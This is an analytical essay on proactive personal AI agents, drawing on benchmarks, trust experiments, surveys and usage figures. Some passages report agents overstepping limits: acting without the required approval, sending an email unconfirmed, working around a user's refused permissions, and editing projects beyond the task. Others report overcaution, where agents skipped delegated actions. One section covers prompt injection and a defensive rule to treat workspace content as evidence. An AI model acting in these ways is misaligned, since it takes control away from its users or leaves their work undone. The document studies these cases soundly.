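In *ProactiveMobile*, Kong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the same judgment on phones. The team, led from the phone maker Xiaomi, assembled 3,660 situations, each with a user profile, the phone's state, outside conditions such as the weather, and the user's recent actions. In some situations the agent should do nothing, and in others it should offer help. For example, if a user who likes the air conditioning at 23°C is almost home on a day above 35°C, the agent should offer to turn it on.

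The success rate is the share of situations in which the model's response matches an accepted answer. The false trigger rate is the share of situations requiring no action in which the model proposes one. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) later used the same test on a newer model, shown in the last row of the table.

| Model | Success rate | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7% | 34% |
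| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 74% |
| o1 | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for this test | 19% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for this test | 35% | 13% |

The three general models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do much better. The marking is also strict, because each situation has at most three accepted actions. Kong and colleagues had six language models guess what the user would want, then had experts review the results. A helpful suggestion that isn't on the list counts as a failure, so a success rate of 19% doesn't mean that people would reject four suggestions out of five.

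The false trigger rates may be worse than they look, because most of what reaches a phone needs no response. Suppose an agent sees 200 events a day and should message the user about five of them. With a false trigger rate of 13%, it sends about 25 unwanted messages a day. Even if it sends all five useful messages, only one in six of its messages is worth reading.

Kong and colleagues reduced the false triggers to 2% by training a model to write out its reasoning before making a recommendation. But the model's success rate fell by more than half, from 19% to 7%, though they describe the drop as slight.

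Assistants that watch live video from a camera the user wears can have the opposite problem and send too many alerts. In *ProactEgoMem* (2026), one model caught up to 79.5% of the moments that called for a notification, but almost every model's precision was below 10%. A model can catch most of the important moments by alerting constantly, but few people would leave such alerts switched on.

### Simulated users

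In most of these tests, nobody reacts to the agent. But *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play the user of a simulated phone. To send a text, this user has to open the messaging app, find the conversation and type, while the assistant can read and change everything directly. The assistant watches and either waits or proposes an action, which it carries out only if the user accepts. For example, if a roommate texts that they are out of soap while the user has a half-finished shopping list, the assistant might offer to add soap.

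Seven models each attempted 143 tasks four times. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about 42% of the time. Claude made a proposal on 13% of its turns and had 78% of them accepted, while Gemini made one on 19% of its turns and had 67% accepted. Gemini therefore interrupted the user more often for about the same success rate.

Neither was consistent. Claude completed 61% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 18% all four times. The lower figure matters more for a personal agent, because someone who has seen it handle one dinner invitation will expect it to handle similar ones.

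The test also showed how a good proposal can come too early. A phone notification contains only the beginning of an email, but the assistant can read all of it. If it immediately suggests a meeting based on the full text, the user doesn't yet know what the proposal refers to and may read the email first. The simulated user looked for more information in response to 18% of Claude's proposals and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a small model that can run on a phone. Nathani and colleagues suggest that the assistant would have done better to wait until the user had read the email.

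An assistant can also learn how often to make recommendations. *ProPerSim* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) simulated 14 days at home for 32 people with different personalities. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant decided whether to recommend something, and a language model playing the resident rated the decision from 0 to 4 on content, frequency, timing and manner. The researchers had checked these criteria in a survey of 353 real people. They retrained the assistant on the ratings at the end of each simulated day.

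The assistant's average score rose from 2.2 to 3.3, and its recommendations fell from 24 an hour, the most the setup allowed, to about six. Six an hour is 96 over a 16-hour day, more texts than almost anyone would put up with, though Kim and colleagues call this rate user-friendly. The assistant clearly learned to please the simulated residents, but they seem to tolerate far more recommendations than people would.

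In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can save its user effort by working between messages. After each exchange, their system predicts what the user will need next and gathers information about it. It then sends the result, holds it for a later reply or stores it. Across 200 invented scenarios, simulated users needed 6.9 turns on average to get everything they wanted, compared with 8.1 when using a system that waited for questions. Measured user effort fell by 11.7%, and the rate of unsupported or false statements fell by 28.1%.

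The scenarios suited this kind of preparation because Hu and colleagues wrote them as chains of needs, where later needs could be predicted from earlier ones. The simulated user also skipped any question that the agent had already answered. A real user would have to notice the answer and read any material that turned out to be useless. The 14.8% reduction in turns is therefore closer to a best case than to what people should expect from their own agents.

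### A week in Proactivity-Gym

Proactivity-Gym, by Oh and colleagues, is closer to everyday use of a personal agent. It has ten scenarios, each lasting seven to ten simulated days and each with three versions of the user. The Reviewer wants to approve changes, the Planner lets the agent prepare work within a task, and the Operator delegates specified actions completely.

In one scenario, a user named Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. The agent should work out that Jordan's laptop also needs a £10 cable, and check the stock the next morning. By then, Jordan has only 20 minutes on the phone, which isn't enough for both a 10-minute review of the purchase and a 20-minute discussion of the warranty. Orders close at noon but the warranty can wait, so the agent should raise the purchase now and put off the warranty until Sunday. If Jordan is an Operator, the agent may place the £160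 order itself, but otherwise it has to ask.

Oh and colleagues tested nine models in three harnesses: OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They didn't use every pairing, so there were 23 combinations, with 90 runs of each. They scored the quality of the agent's work, how often it set the right priorities, and how often it went exactly as far as the user wanted. Some of the results were:

| Model and harness | Quality of work (0–100) | Right priorities | Went as far as the user wanted |
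|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67 | 62% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 63 | 41% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57 | 26% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 57 | 19% | 50% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, OpenClaw | 45 | 7% | 47% |

The scores in the last column are all close to one half. Better models do better work, but they are hardly better at judging how much the user wants them to do. When the user had delegated an action, the agents erred toward caution, and in 77% of those cases they finished without a valid attempt to carry it out. The main tests ran with reasoning switched off. Turning it up to the highest setting raised GPT-5.6 Sol's quality score in Codex from 50 to 59, but barely changed its score for going as far as the user wanted.

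The harness also affects performance. Claude Opus 5 set the right priorities in 62% of its runs in OpenClaw but only 41% in Claude Code, so a model's score in one harness can't simply be applied to every product that uses the model.

The priorities score gives an agent credit only if it explicitly puts off the less urgent task. An agent that reviews Jordan's purchase and says nothing about the warranty gets no credit. Agents attended to the urgent task immediately in 44% of runs, but explicitly deferred the other one in only 11%. There is good reason to penalize silence about the warranty, since the agent could have forgotten it, but some agents with low scores probably had their priorities right.

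Two other language models read the records of each run and rated how much the user would trust the agent. They gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, even though it misjudged how far to go in nearly half the tasks. Across all runs, their ratings correlated at 0.70 with the quality of the work and only 0.23 with whether the agent went as far as the user wanted. A company that tests its agent only with such judges could easily miss behavior that makes real users stop trusting it.

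### Spam and attacks

High scores on these tests don't show that an agent can resist prompt injection. Nathani and colleagues added irrelevant notifications, such as promotional emails, at up to six a minute. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's success rate held steady, while GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Flash's fell. But an agent that can ignore an advertisement may still follow instructions in an email written to deceive it. Chen and colleagues told their agent to treat everything in the workspace as evidence and never as instructions, but Lambert warned that this kind of prompt-based control is weak.

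To measure an agent's resistance to hostile instructions, researchers have to plant them in the emails or web pages it reads and count how many it obeys. The resulting attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If each hostile email has a 1% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of at least one success. The rate also depends on whether the attackers can adjust their text after each failure, as real ones can. The harm depends on what the agent can do. An agent that obeys one attack in a hundred and can send money may be more dangerous than one that obeys one in ten and can only draft replies.

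### Why the inboxes are invented

Real inboxes would make better tests, but they are hard to get. *Beyond Reactivity* (2025) explains that collecting a person's documents over a long period raises privacy concerns, and that labeling them takes a lot of work. Its test therefore uses generated data, as does *ProEvent* (2026), which asks agents to track a user's upcoming events from group chats. Human reviewers checked the *ProEvent* chats for realism, and the paper found that models struggled with overlapping conversations and irrelevant messages, which are common in real threads.

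*ProAgentBench* (2026) is an exception, built from more than 500 hours of volunteers' real computer use. But the volunteers came from a limited range of professions and regions, and strict privacy filters may have removed many of the moments that involved sensitive information. Even this test may therefore reveal little about how agents handle messages about health or money, where they could help most and where a mistake would be most upsetting.

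Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users also don't get tired, have moods or juggle several things at once, and don't differ in how readily they trust an assistant. Some real people would accept proposals without checking them. A test can't reveal approval fatigue if its simulated user reads later requests as carefully as the first.

Researchers also measure different things, so a 42% success rate on one test and 19% on another can't be compared. *Proactive Computing* (2026) calls for standard benchmarks that cover false interventions, timing, trust, privacy and user control, as well as accuracy.

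### Experiments with people

Researchers were measuring trust in proactive assistants before language models made today's agents possible. In 2021, Matthias Kraus and colleagues studied people's trust in a scripted assistant, and in 2023 they trained a dialogue system using both task success and a model of the user's trust. Oh and colleagues build on this work. Their study in which people lost trust in an agent that skipped an approval also measured trust separately from task success, with agents that can change a user's calendar or place an order.

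The study's 30 participants were 24 students and six working professionals, all regular users of language models. They spent an average of 40 to 60 minutes reading 14 scenarios and answering questions as if they were the user. Four of the scenarios were records of a simulated week in which the agent always did its work correctly but didn't always respect the user's wishes about approval.

In one record, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always ask before adding a review session to the calendar. On Day 2, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On Day 4, it adds another without asking, choosing a free slot and the right material. Participants rated their trust in the agent from 1 to 5 on Days 2, 4 and 7.

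Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent that had ignored them began to respect them. When an agent respected the user's wishes, broke them once and then respected them again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated its handling of the final task at 4.71, so they approved of the action but still doubted the agent. This loss of trust resembles a 2015 finding by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

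Asking for approval too often also reduced trust. One participant stopped trusting an agent that twice asked for approval after the user had told it not to. But participants were much more forgiving of needless questions than of unauthorized actions. Oh and colleagues had participants choose between an agent that did flawless work but ignored the user's wishes about approval and one that respected those wishes but left out some details. When the user wanted to approve actions, participants chose the agent that respected this 68% of the time. When the user had delegated the job completely, they chose it only 15% of the time. Most participants would rather answer a needless question than accept incomplete work, but they would accept incomplete work to avoid an unauthorized action.

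This result is a reason for agents to ask when they are unsure what they are allowed to do, and another reason to doubt benchmarks that count every question as a failure. The comparison covered only four scenarios (study sessions, groceries, a delivery and an email), so the result could differ for actions that matter less than a calendar entry or more than a grocery order.

In the study's tests of timing, participants accepted correct help that competed with their current task only 27% of the time. They accepted help prepared overnight 98% of the time, even when they would have to correct it in the morning, and were willing to spend an average of 20 minutes doing so. However, interruption wasn't the only drawback of immediate help. In one scenario, it used up AI credits that the user needed to finish a job application due that day. When immediate help took nothing away from the current task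 and needed only ten minutes of review, 64% still preferred to have the work done overnight, which is a fairer estimate of the effect of timing alone. About a third wanted the help immediately, and one of them explained that someone who is awake can correct the agent before it goes too far in the wrong direction.

These results are good evidence of what people think an agent should do, but weaker evidence of what they would do with their own agents, because the participants risked nothing and the sample was small and unusually familiar with AI. The survey also repeated the user's instructions above each record, so participants could easily spot when the agent broke them. In a real messaging thread, the user might forget what she said on Monday or never notice the extra calendar entry, and her trust would then stay high even though the agent had broken her instructions.

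The simulated week also took only minutes to read. That is long enough to show that one unauthorized action can lower trust, but too short for anyone to get tired of approving review sessions and tell the agent to stop asking. A better experiment would randomly assign people to versions of an agent that ask more or less often, connect the agent to their real accounts, and follow them for at least a month. It would also record which requests they read, which mistakes they catch, and how much they say they trust the agent.

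## What users say in interviews and surveys

Most people who answer survey questions about personal agents have to imagine one, and the participants in Oh and colleagues' experiment read about someone else's agent. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 students used an agent themselves and rated it after each task.

### Twenty students and an email

All 20 participants were computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. They knew ChatGPT, and 12 had tried a tool that acts for its user, mostly only a few times, but none had used OpenClaw. In a session of about 45 minutes, each student gave OpenClaw the same five jobs, using invented documents and a test email account. After each job, they answered seven questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the average answers to three of these questions.

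| Job | How well it succeeded | Trust in the agent | Wish that it would ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two busy days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

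OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about this job, all 20 students mentioned that OpenClaw hadn't asked for confirmation, and 18 wanted a preview. Students trusted OpenClaw significantly less with this job than with three of the other four, and their wish to be asked first was significantly stronger than for any of the other four.

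Delegation regret is wishing afterwards that one hadn't handed a task to an agent. Pochampally and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for users who accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without explicit authorization. One student, for example, thought it risky to let OpenClaw send the email unchecked, but added that "it did a good job with the information provided". The planning task prompted a milder form of this regret. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved the schedule as a file, and one complained that it hadn't mentioned this.

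The researchers conclude that the students objected to unauthorized action more than to wrong output. The email is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the students also thought it was the job OpenClaw did worst, and poor work may explain some of the lost trust. They had also told OpenClaw to send it, whereas the agent in Oh and colleagues' study broke an explicit instruction to ask. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send the email but still wanted a safeguard, because seeing the draft might have suggested something to add or leave out. For designers, this means that a user who asks an agent to write and send an email hasn't yet approved its wording.

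Pochampally and colleagues also argue that irreversible actions visible to other people reduce trust more than high stakes do. The students trusted OpenClaw with the assignment check, where a mistake could have hurt their grade. But OpenClaw only named the right file and looked for missing materials, so the students could check its answer before handing anything in. A fairer comparison would have had OpenClaw submit the assignment. The researchers acknowledge that the two jobs differ in several ways and that everyone did them in the same order.

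The study shows more convincingly that people's trust in an agent varies by task. Within 45 minutes, the students were content to let OpenClaw search files or compare job offers by itself, but wanted it to stop before it wrote to a professor. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 considered it riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 considered it more capable. Nobody refused to use it again, but nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks.

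### People who answer approval requests all day

The students used one agent for less than an hour, while programmers who work with agents such as Claude Code may have to answer approval requests every few minutes for months. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 18 software practitioners, half of them in Sweden, and a later survey of 115 others to see how many recognized what the interviewees had described. Of the survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

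They judged a request partly by its scope. Almost all (98%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access, and 81% were more willing to grant permissions with clear boundaries. Two-thirds were less likely to agree to a request that didn't fit the task. But boundaries didn't always limit the agent to the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too.

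Users also considered risk. About 77% looked more carefully at requests to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, and 62% would never let an agent see sensitive data. Although 69% were less likely to allow deletion, only 23% ruled it out. This may be partly because programmers can often recover deleted files. One interviewee, whose agent once asked to delete the entire C drive, relied on backups and on Git, which stores earlier versions of files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that an approval request should state whether the user can undo the action, and how.

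After the same interviewee refused permission several times, Codex stopped asking and carried on another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with the refusals. A refusal can mean "not like this" or "not at all", and an agent can't tell which from a click on "refuse". If the traveler refuses a $400 seat, she may be glad when her agent finds one for $250, but not when it books her on a night bus.

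Most of the practitioners knew that their attention varied. About 48% said they read requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said that, with three hours to deliver some work, they read none of the code and shipped it once it passed a test. An interviewee who used to worry about permissions "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

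They also watched more closely when the work was important or risky (70%) and less closely once an agent had proved reliable (32%). Watching a reliable agent less closely is sensible if it keeps doing the same kind of work. Fatigue and deadlines are worse reasons to stop watching, because they don't affect how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against products that learn from past approvals, because such products could treat a tired user's clicks as her preferences.

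### From programmers to consumers

Ordinary consumers probably tire of similar requests just as the practitioners do. Requests about calendar entries become as monotonous as requests about code, and people with no professional interest in the agent may lose patience sooner.

The practitioners' ways of staying in control are harder to apply to messaging. Three-quarters of them checked an agent's changes by hand, and 82% were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. Programmers can test new code and restore the previous version if it fails, but a user can't take back an email that a client has already read or test whether a dinner invitation sounds cold.

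Their refusals are also a poor guide to what users of personal agents would refuse. 59% would never let an agent see their email or other personal information, but they lose little by refusing because a programming agent rarely needs email. The traveler's agent needs access to her email to learn that her flight was canceled.

OpenClaw's owners are a closer match, and many of them discuss it on Reddit. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person posts from January to April 2026 by what mattered to the writer and whether the writer had got it. Writers had got what mattered to them in 68% of posts about how well the agent did its job, 35% of posts about the resources it used, and 11% of posts about risk. The low figure for risk isn't surprising, because few people post on Reddit to report that nothing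 went wrong. The complaints about resources are more informative, because hardly any opinion surveys ask about them. But OpenClaw's owners often pay for a cloud model by usage, so resource use may worry them more than it would worry people with a fixed subscription.

### What the public would allow

In October 2026, the research firm Conjointly asked 1,442 Australians and 1,385 Americans which of ten jobs they would let a personal agent do without checking with them first. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*, reported that half of the Australians and 40% of the Americans chose none. The Australians' answers for six of the jobs were:

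| Job done without checking first | Australians who would allow it |
|---|---|
| Add items to a shopping list | 25% |
| Negotiate a lower bill | 19% |
| Manage a calendar | 17% |
| Reserve a restaurant table | 17% |
| Book flights or holidays | 8% |
| Make a purchase | 7% |

The low figures for flights and purchases fit other surveys about money. In April 2026, the research firm Forrester asked online adults in the US, the UK and Canada about agents that complete a purchase and pay autonomously. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* reports that three-quarters were uncomfortable with this, even if they could set spending limits and rules in advance. Forrester's public summary doesn't give the number of respondents.

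Discomfort is lower when the user has asked for the purchase. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. Of those surveyed, 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card for something they had requested, and only 15% would share financial information with an agent. The consulting firm EY surveyed more than 18,000 people in 23 markets and found that 10% had already used an agent to buy something, according to CXM's *Consumers Are Already Letting AI Make Decisions for Them, EY Finds*.

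People are also wary of giving an agent access to their email. The Australian research firm Telsyte found that 24% of respondents were comfortable doing so, compared with 32% for their calendar and under 12% for payment methods (Tarre, 2026, *Australians turn to AI as trust gap widens, study finds*). Only 39% would let AI complete tasks even if they approved the final step. Approval requests may matter a great deal to people who use agents, but they don't persuade most of those who are reluctant to start.

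Letting an agent speak for its user is about as unpopular. In June 2026, 28% of 1,126 American adults told YouGov that they would definitely or probably let AI handle their calls and messages and reply for them without oversight. In YouGov's *AI Usage poll results* (2026), from April, 52% of Americans wouldn't consider using AI even to write an email to someone, and 20% had done so.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study, found greater willingness to delegate, though only among people who had used AI before. In it, 289 American adults each judged nine scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to delegate communication and travel, and less willing to delegate physical health, mental health and work. Many wanted the AI to do most of a task while they kept the final say. This could explain why people welcome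 help with their messages even though the students strongly disliked the email to the professor, which left them no final say.

People who expected to lose some personal fulfillment by delegating a task wanted less automation. Privacy worries had no separate association with how much automation people wanted once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for other factors, including trust in the agent. Privacy may still matter to them, since people who worry about their data probably trust the agent less.

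### Age and country

Older people are consistently more reluctant, but the youngest aren't always the most willing. In Conjointly's survey, 38% of Australians under 30 would consider using a personal agent, compared with 34% of those aged 30 to 55 and 12% of those over 55. In SEON's survey, 65% of Boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, compared with 34% of Millennials and 47% of Gen Z, the youngest group.

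Americans seem somewhat more willing than Australians or Britons to let AI act for them. Conjointly asked its American and Australian samples the same questions, and the ten-point gap in the share who would allow none of the jobs is too large to be due to chance. In a survey of 3,000 consumers by the payments company Aevi, 32% of Americans and 20% of Britons were comfortable letting AI select payment options (Digital Transactions, 2026). The gap was smaller in YouGov's December 2025 polls, in which 68% of Americans wouldn't let AI act without specific approval and 72% of Britons wouldn't trust it to act for them without approval.

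Widespread use of AI in a country doesn't necessarily mean that people delegate tasks to it. In EY's survey of 23 markets, 85% of Finns used AI, the highest share among the Nordic countries, but Finland ranked near the bottom for its use of autonomous AI and attitudes toward it.

### Wishes that collide

Students, programmers and consumers ask for many of the same things. They want the agent to confirm before it does something irreversible or visible to others, to have separate settings for separate tasks, to keep a record they can read, and to interrupt them rarely. Each request is reasonable, but an agent can't fully satisfy all of them.

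An agent that mostly searches and plans can ask for confirmation without interrupting the user often, because it seldom does anything that other people see. This is hardly possible for an agent that handles correspondence. Someone else sees every email it sends, and the email can't be taken back, so a user with the students' preferences would have to approve each one.

Separate settings should reduce the number of questions the agent asks, but the user has to choose them. Ten kinds of job, each with different rules for coworkers and strangers, require 20 choices before the agent does anything. Pochampally and colleagues expect that people given too many options will settle for something too permissive or too strict. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which people could write standing rules before supervising a simulated day of agent actions. Participants chose "ask" for most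 of the rules, so the agent still had to interrupt them.

Of the software practitioners, 58% wanted a lasting log of what the agent had done, but 42% sometimes skipped the reasoning that agents already show them because they were short of time, tired or faced with too much information. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important parts easier to find. If a language model chose those parts, it could leave out a mistake the user needed to see. Ordinary code could instead list every email sent, payment made and file deleted at the top of the log, with the rest underneath.

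Consumers put more emphasis on help after a mistake. When SEON asked what would increase their trust, half chose human support if something went wrong, and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Among those with an opinion, 65% thought the company behind the agent should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction the agent completed, and only 14% would blame themselves. This expectation is in tension with the wish to approve purchases, because confirming a payment, even without reading it, makes it easier for the company to argue that the user should bear the loss.

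### Limits of stated attitudes

Many respondents have little idea what a personal agent is. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in February for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and fewer than 1% named agents. Yet 68% of SEON's respondents said they used an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week. Conjointly surveyed Americans at about the same time and found that only 32% would consider using a personal agent. Most of SEON's weekly users were probably thinking of ChatGPT or something similar, so it is hard to tell what kind of AI they had in mind when they expressed worry about their credit cards.

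The wording of a question can also change the results considerably. Chain Store Age's *Accenture* reports that in a survey of more than 25,000 consumers, 74% would trust a personal agent more than their best friend to make a purchase for them. But Hale's *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (2026) says that only one in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without their approval. The best friend is a weak comparison, since few people let their friends shop for them. Digital Transactions' *A Survey Shows a Need to Bolster Trust in Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that when YouGov asked 2,080 British adults about everyday purchases, 19% trusted AI agents to follow their guidance and 55% trusted a human expert.

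Some survey sponsors also have a stake in the results. In a Harris Poll survey for Visa, trust rose to 61% when the question described Visa as securing the transaction.

Regular users of AI are far more willing to delegate to it. In YouGov's June survey, 52% of people who used AI tools at least daily would let AI negotiate a major purchase for them, compared with 8% of those who never used it. Experience may have made daily users more confident, or confident people may have been the first to take up AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they got an agent. Daily users also don't necessarily understand AI well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 82% of them said they knew the basics of how AI works, but on average they got only 49% right when asked whether 12 statements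 about AI were accurate.

Conjointly, Telsyte and SEON used different questions and samples, but all three found people more relaxed about their calendars than about their money. That ranking is more dependable than any single percentage, and a company could reasonably use it to decide which permissions to leave off by default.

Answers about people's own habits need the most caution. In the survey of software practitioners, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Nearly three-quarters of respondents felt they fully understood what their agents did, but when interviewees had to explain it in their own words, almost half described partial understanding or none.

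## What usage records show about approval and continued use

Software practitioners relied on memory when they told Salerno and colleagues how closely they read permission requests. The companies that make agents have better records, because their software can log every request a user approves or refuses and every day the user returns. But companies usually publish only the figures that support a point about their own product, so it matters exactly what each figure measures.

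### What a 93% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests. This could mean that users weren't reading the requests, but careful users would also have approved nearly all of them if nearly all were reasonable.

A bad request here is one the user would refuse after thinking it over. The table shows three imaginary sets of 1,000 requests. In each, the user approves 930 and refuses 70.

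| | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 60 | 57 | 13 | 3 |
| Careless user, same agent | 60 | 6 | 64 | 54 |
| Fairly careless user, worse agent | 200 | 70 | 0 | 130 |

All three users approve 93% of requests, but the careful user catches 95% of the bad ones, while the other two catch 10% and 35%. To know whether approval requests protect anyone, we would need to know the share of bad requests that users catch.

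Users approved 93% of requests and refused 7%, so if more than 7% were bad, users must have approved some of the bad ones. If 10% were bad, for example, they approved at least three in ten of those.

The rate is also an average over requests, so it mostly reflects the heaviest users. Suppose one programmer answers 900 requests and approves 95% of them, while ten others answer ten requests each and approve 75%. The overall approval rate is 93%, even though ten of the eleven programmers refuse a quarter of their requests.

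An approval rate also depends on what the agent asks about. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can do much of its work without asking, and permission requests fell by 84%, leaving 16 of every 100. If those 16 included all seven that users would have refused, the approval rate would drop to 56% without users becoming more careful. So a low approval rate may only mean that the agent no longer asks about harmless actions.

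Anthropic thinks its users suffered from approval fatigue and reports that the problem appeared within weeks. This fits what a third of the surveyed practitioners said about themselves. A rising approval rate would be weaker evidence of fatigue, because the rate would also rise if the agent improved or its users learned to give clearer instructions.

A company could measure the catch rate directly by planting bad requests, much as employers send their staff fake phishing emails. The traveler's agent might ask to send her itinerary to someone she doesn't know, and the harness would discard the email even if she approved it. Planting one request for each of 10,000 users would measure the average catch rate to within about a percentage point. The company could also randomly choose whether each user sees the planted request second or twentieth that day, and the difference in catch rates would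 measure approval fatigue. Users should agree to such tests beforehand and be told afterwards which request was fake.

### How supervision changes with experience

Auto-approval lets Claude Code act without asking the user each time. Experienced users auto-approve actions about twice as often as new users, and they also interrupt the agent more often while it is working. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users have stopped checking every step and now intervene only when the agent goes off track.

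That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may occur simply because users who let the agent run must interrupt it to stop it, whereas those who approve each step can refuse one. Suppose a new user refuses seven requests a day and interrupts once, and an experienced user refuses two and interrupts three times. The experienced user interrupts more but stops the agent five times a day instead of eight. A fair comparison would count refusals and interruptions together, and would also count how often the agent needed stopping.

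The comparison is also between different people. Programmers who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced, so those who remained may have trusted it more from their first day.

Interrupting an agent works less well for personal errands, because the traveler's agent can send an email in a moment, and she may be asleep when it does. A delay would restore some of her control. If the agent texted her that it would email her client in 15 minutes, she could stop it, provided she saw the text in time.

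Meta's shopping figures are also relevant to approval, because Muse asks before it buys anything. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), which includes an abridged Chinese translation of Meta's October 21 earnings call, reports that more than a quarter of Muse's users did something related to shopping, with an average order above $200. 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈* says that more than a quarter placed orders, which is a stronger claim, since people can compare prices without buying.

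Even on the weaker reading, many people have approved substantial purchases. In its first week, Muse handled so much spending that Meta had to get the payments company Stripe to raise its credit limits. This is consistent with the surveys in which few people would let an agent buy things without checking, because Muse's users had a chance to check. To judge how well they checked, we would need to know how many proposed purchases they refused and how many they approved but later returned.

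### Muse's first six weeks

Muse had a modest start, with more than 83,000 US iOS downloads reported on September 11, three days after launch (Sunil, 2026, *Meta’s Muse AI assistant tops 83,000 US iOS downloads after launch*). A week later, it overtook ChatGPT as the top free iPhone app in the US (Hall, 2026, *Meta's new Muse AI agent app overtakes ChatGPT as top iPhone app*). By October 1, it had passed 5 million downloads (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days of launch (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads*).

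App Store rank mainly reflects new downloads, so an app that lost every user after a day could stay at the top if enough new people kept downloading it. This limits what Muse's lead on October 27 can show about continued use. Siegler took that lead as a sign that Muse wasn't a fad, unlike Sora, OpenAI's video app, which faded.

Meta also paid to attract them. Sensor Tower estimated that 39% of Meta's US advertising spending went to promoting Muse in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. 男子ハック's *MetaのAIアプリ「Muse」、米国1000万ダウンロードを40日で突破* (2026), a Japanese report on the same data, adds that ChatGPT's app had only 3.7 million US downloads in its first 40 days. This comparison makes Muse look somewhat more popular than it was, because people had already been using ChatGPT on the web for months before its app came out.

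If the two download totals are comparable, Muse's average daily downloads rose from about 220,000 up to October 1 to 300,000 over the next 17 days. Growth can look slower in October because the percentage rate fell, as it almost always does once a total becomes large.

*Meta Climbs 4% on Muse Retention Data* (Moadel, 2026) reported on October 12 that Sensor Tower's retention figures showed users "drifting away within days". The same article gives an estimate from another research firm, Similarweb, of 2.182 million daily users on October 5, with use rising through the month. These findings can both be true, since an app can lose many of its users and still grow if new ones arrive faster than others leave.

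### Who counts as a user

According to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, Meta's internal data showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. So about a million people used Muse each week without prompting it. Some may have read a reminder or approved something Muse suggested.

With a reactive chatbot, the two figures would be nearly the same, because nothing happens until the user types. With a proactive agent, the company has to decide whether to count someone who only reads the agent's messages as an active user, or someone who has signed a lease while her agent keeps checking apartment listings. An agent can also raise its own figures by texting people more often. A simple count of the day's users will include even someone who opens the app only to turn off its notifications.

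Zuckerberg told investors on October 21 that about 25% of the people who had set up Muse used it on any given day. With 10 million set-ups, that is about 2.5 million people. 华尔街见闻 reported this as 25% of users opening Muse every day, which is a different claim. Under Zuckerberg's figure, the same 2.5 million people might use Muse daily while the other 7.5 million have abandoned it, or all 10 million might use it about every fourth day. The second pattern could be healthy for an agent that people need mainly for errands.

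Recent arrivals also make up a good part of any day's total. Suppose 300,000 people start using Muse each day and 73% of them return the next day, as Sensor Tower estimates. About 520,000 people would then be on their first or second day, a fifth of the 2.5 million total. If Meta stopped advertising and new people stopped joining, the daily figure would fall even if nobody else changed their habits.

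### How many people came back

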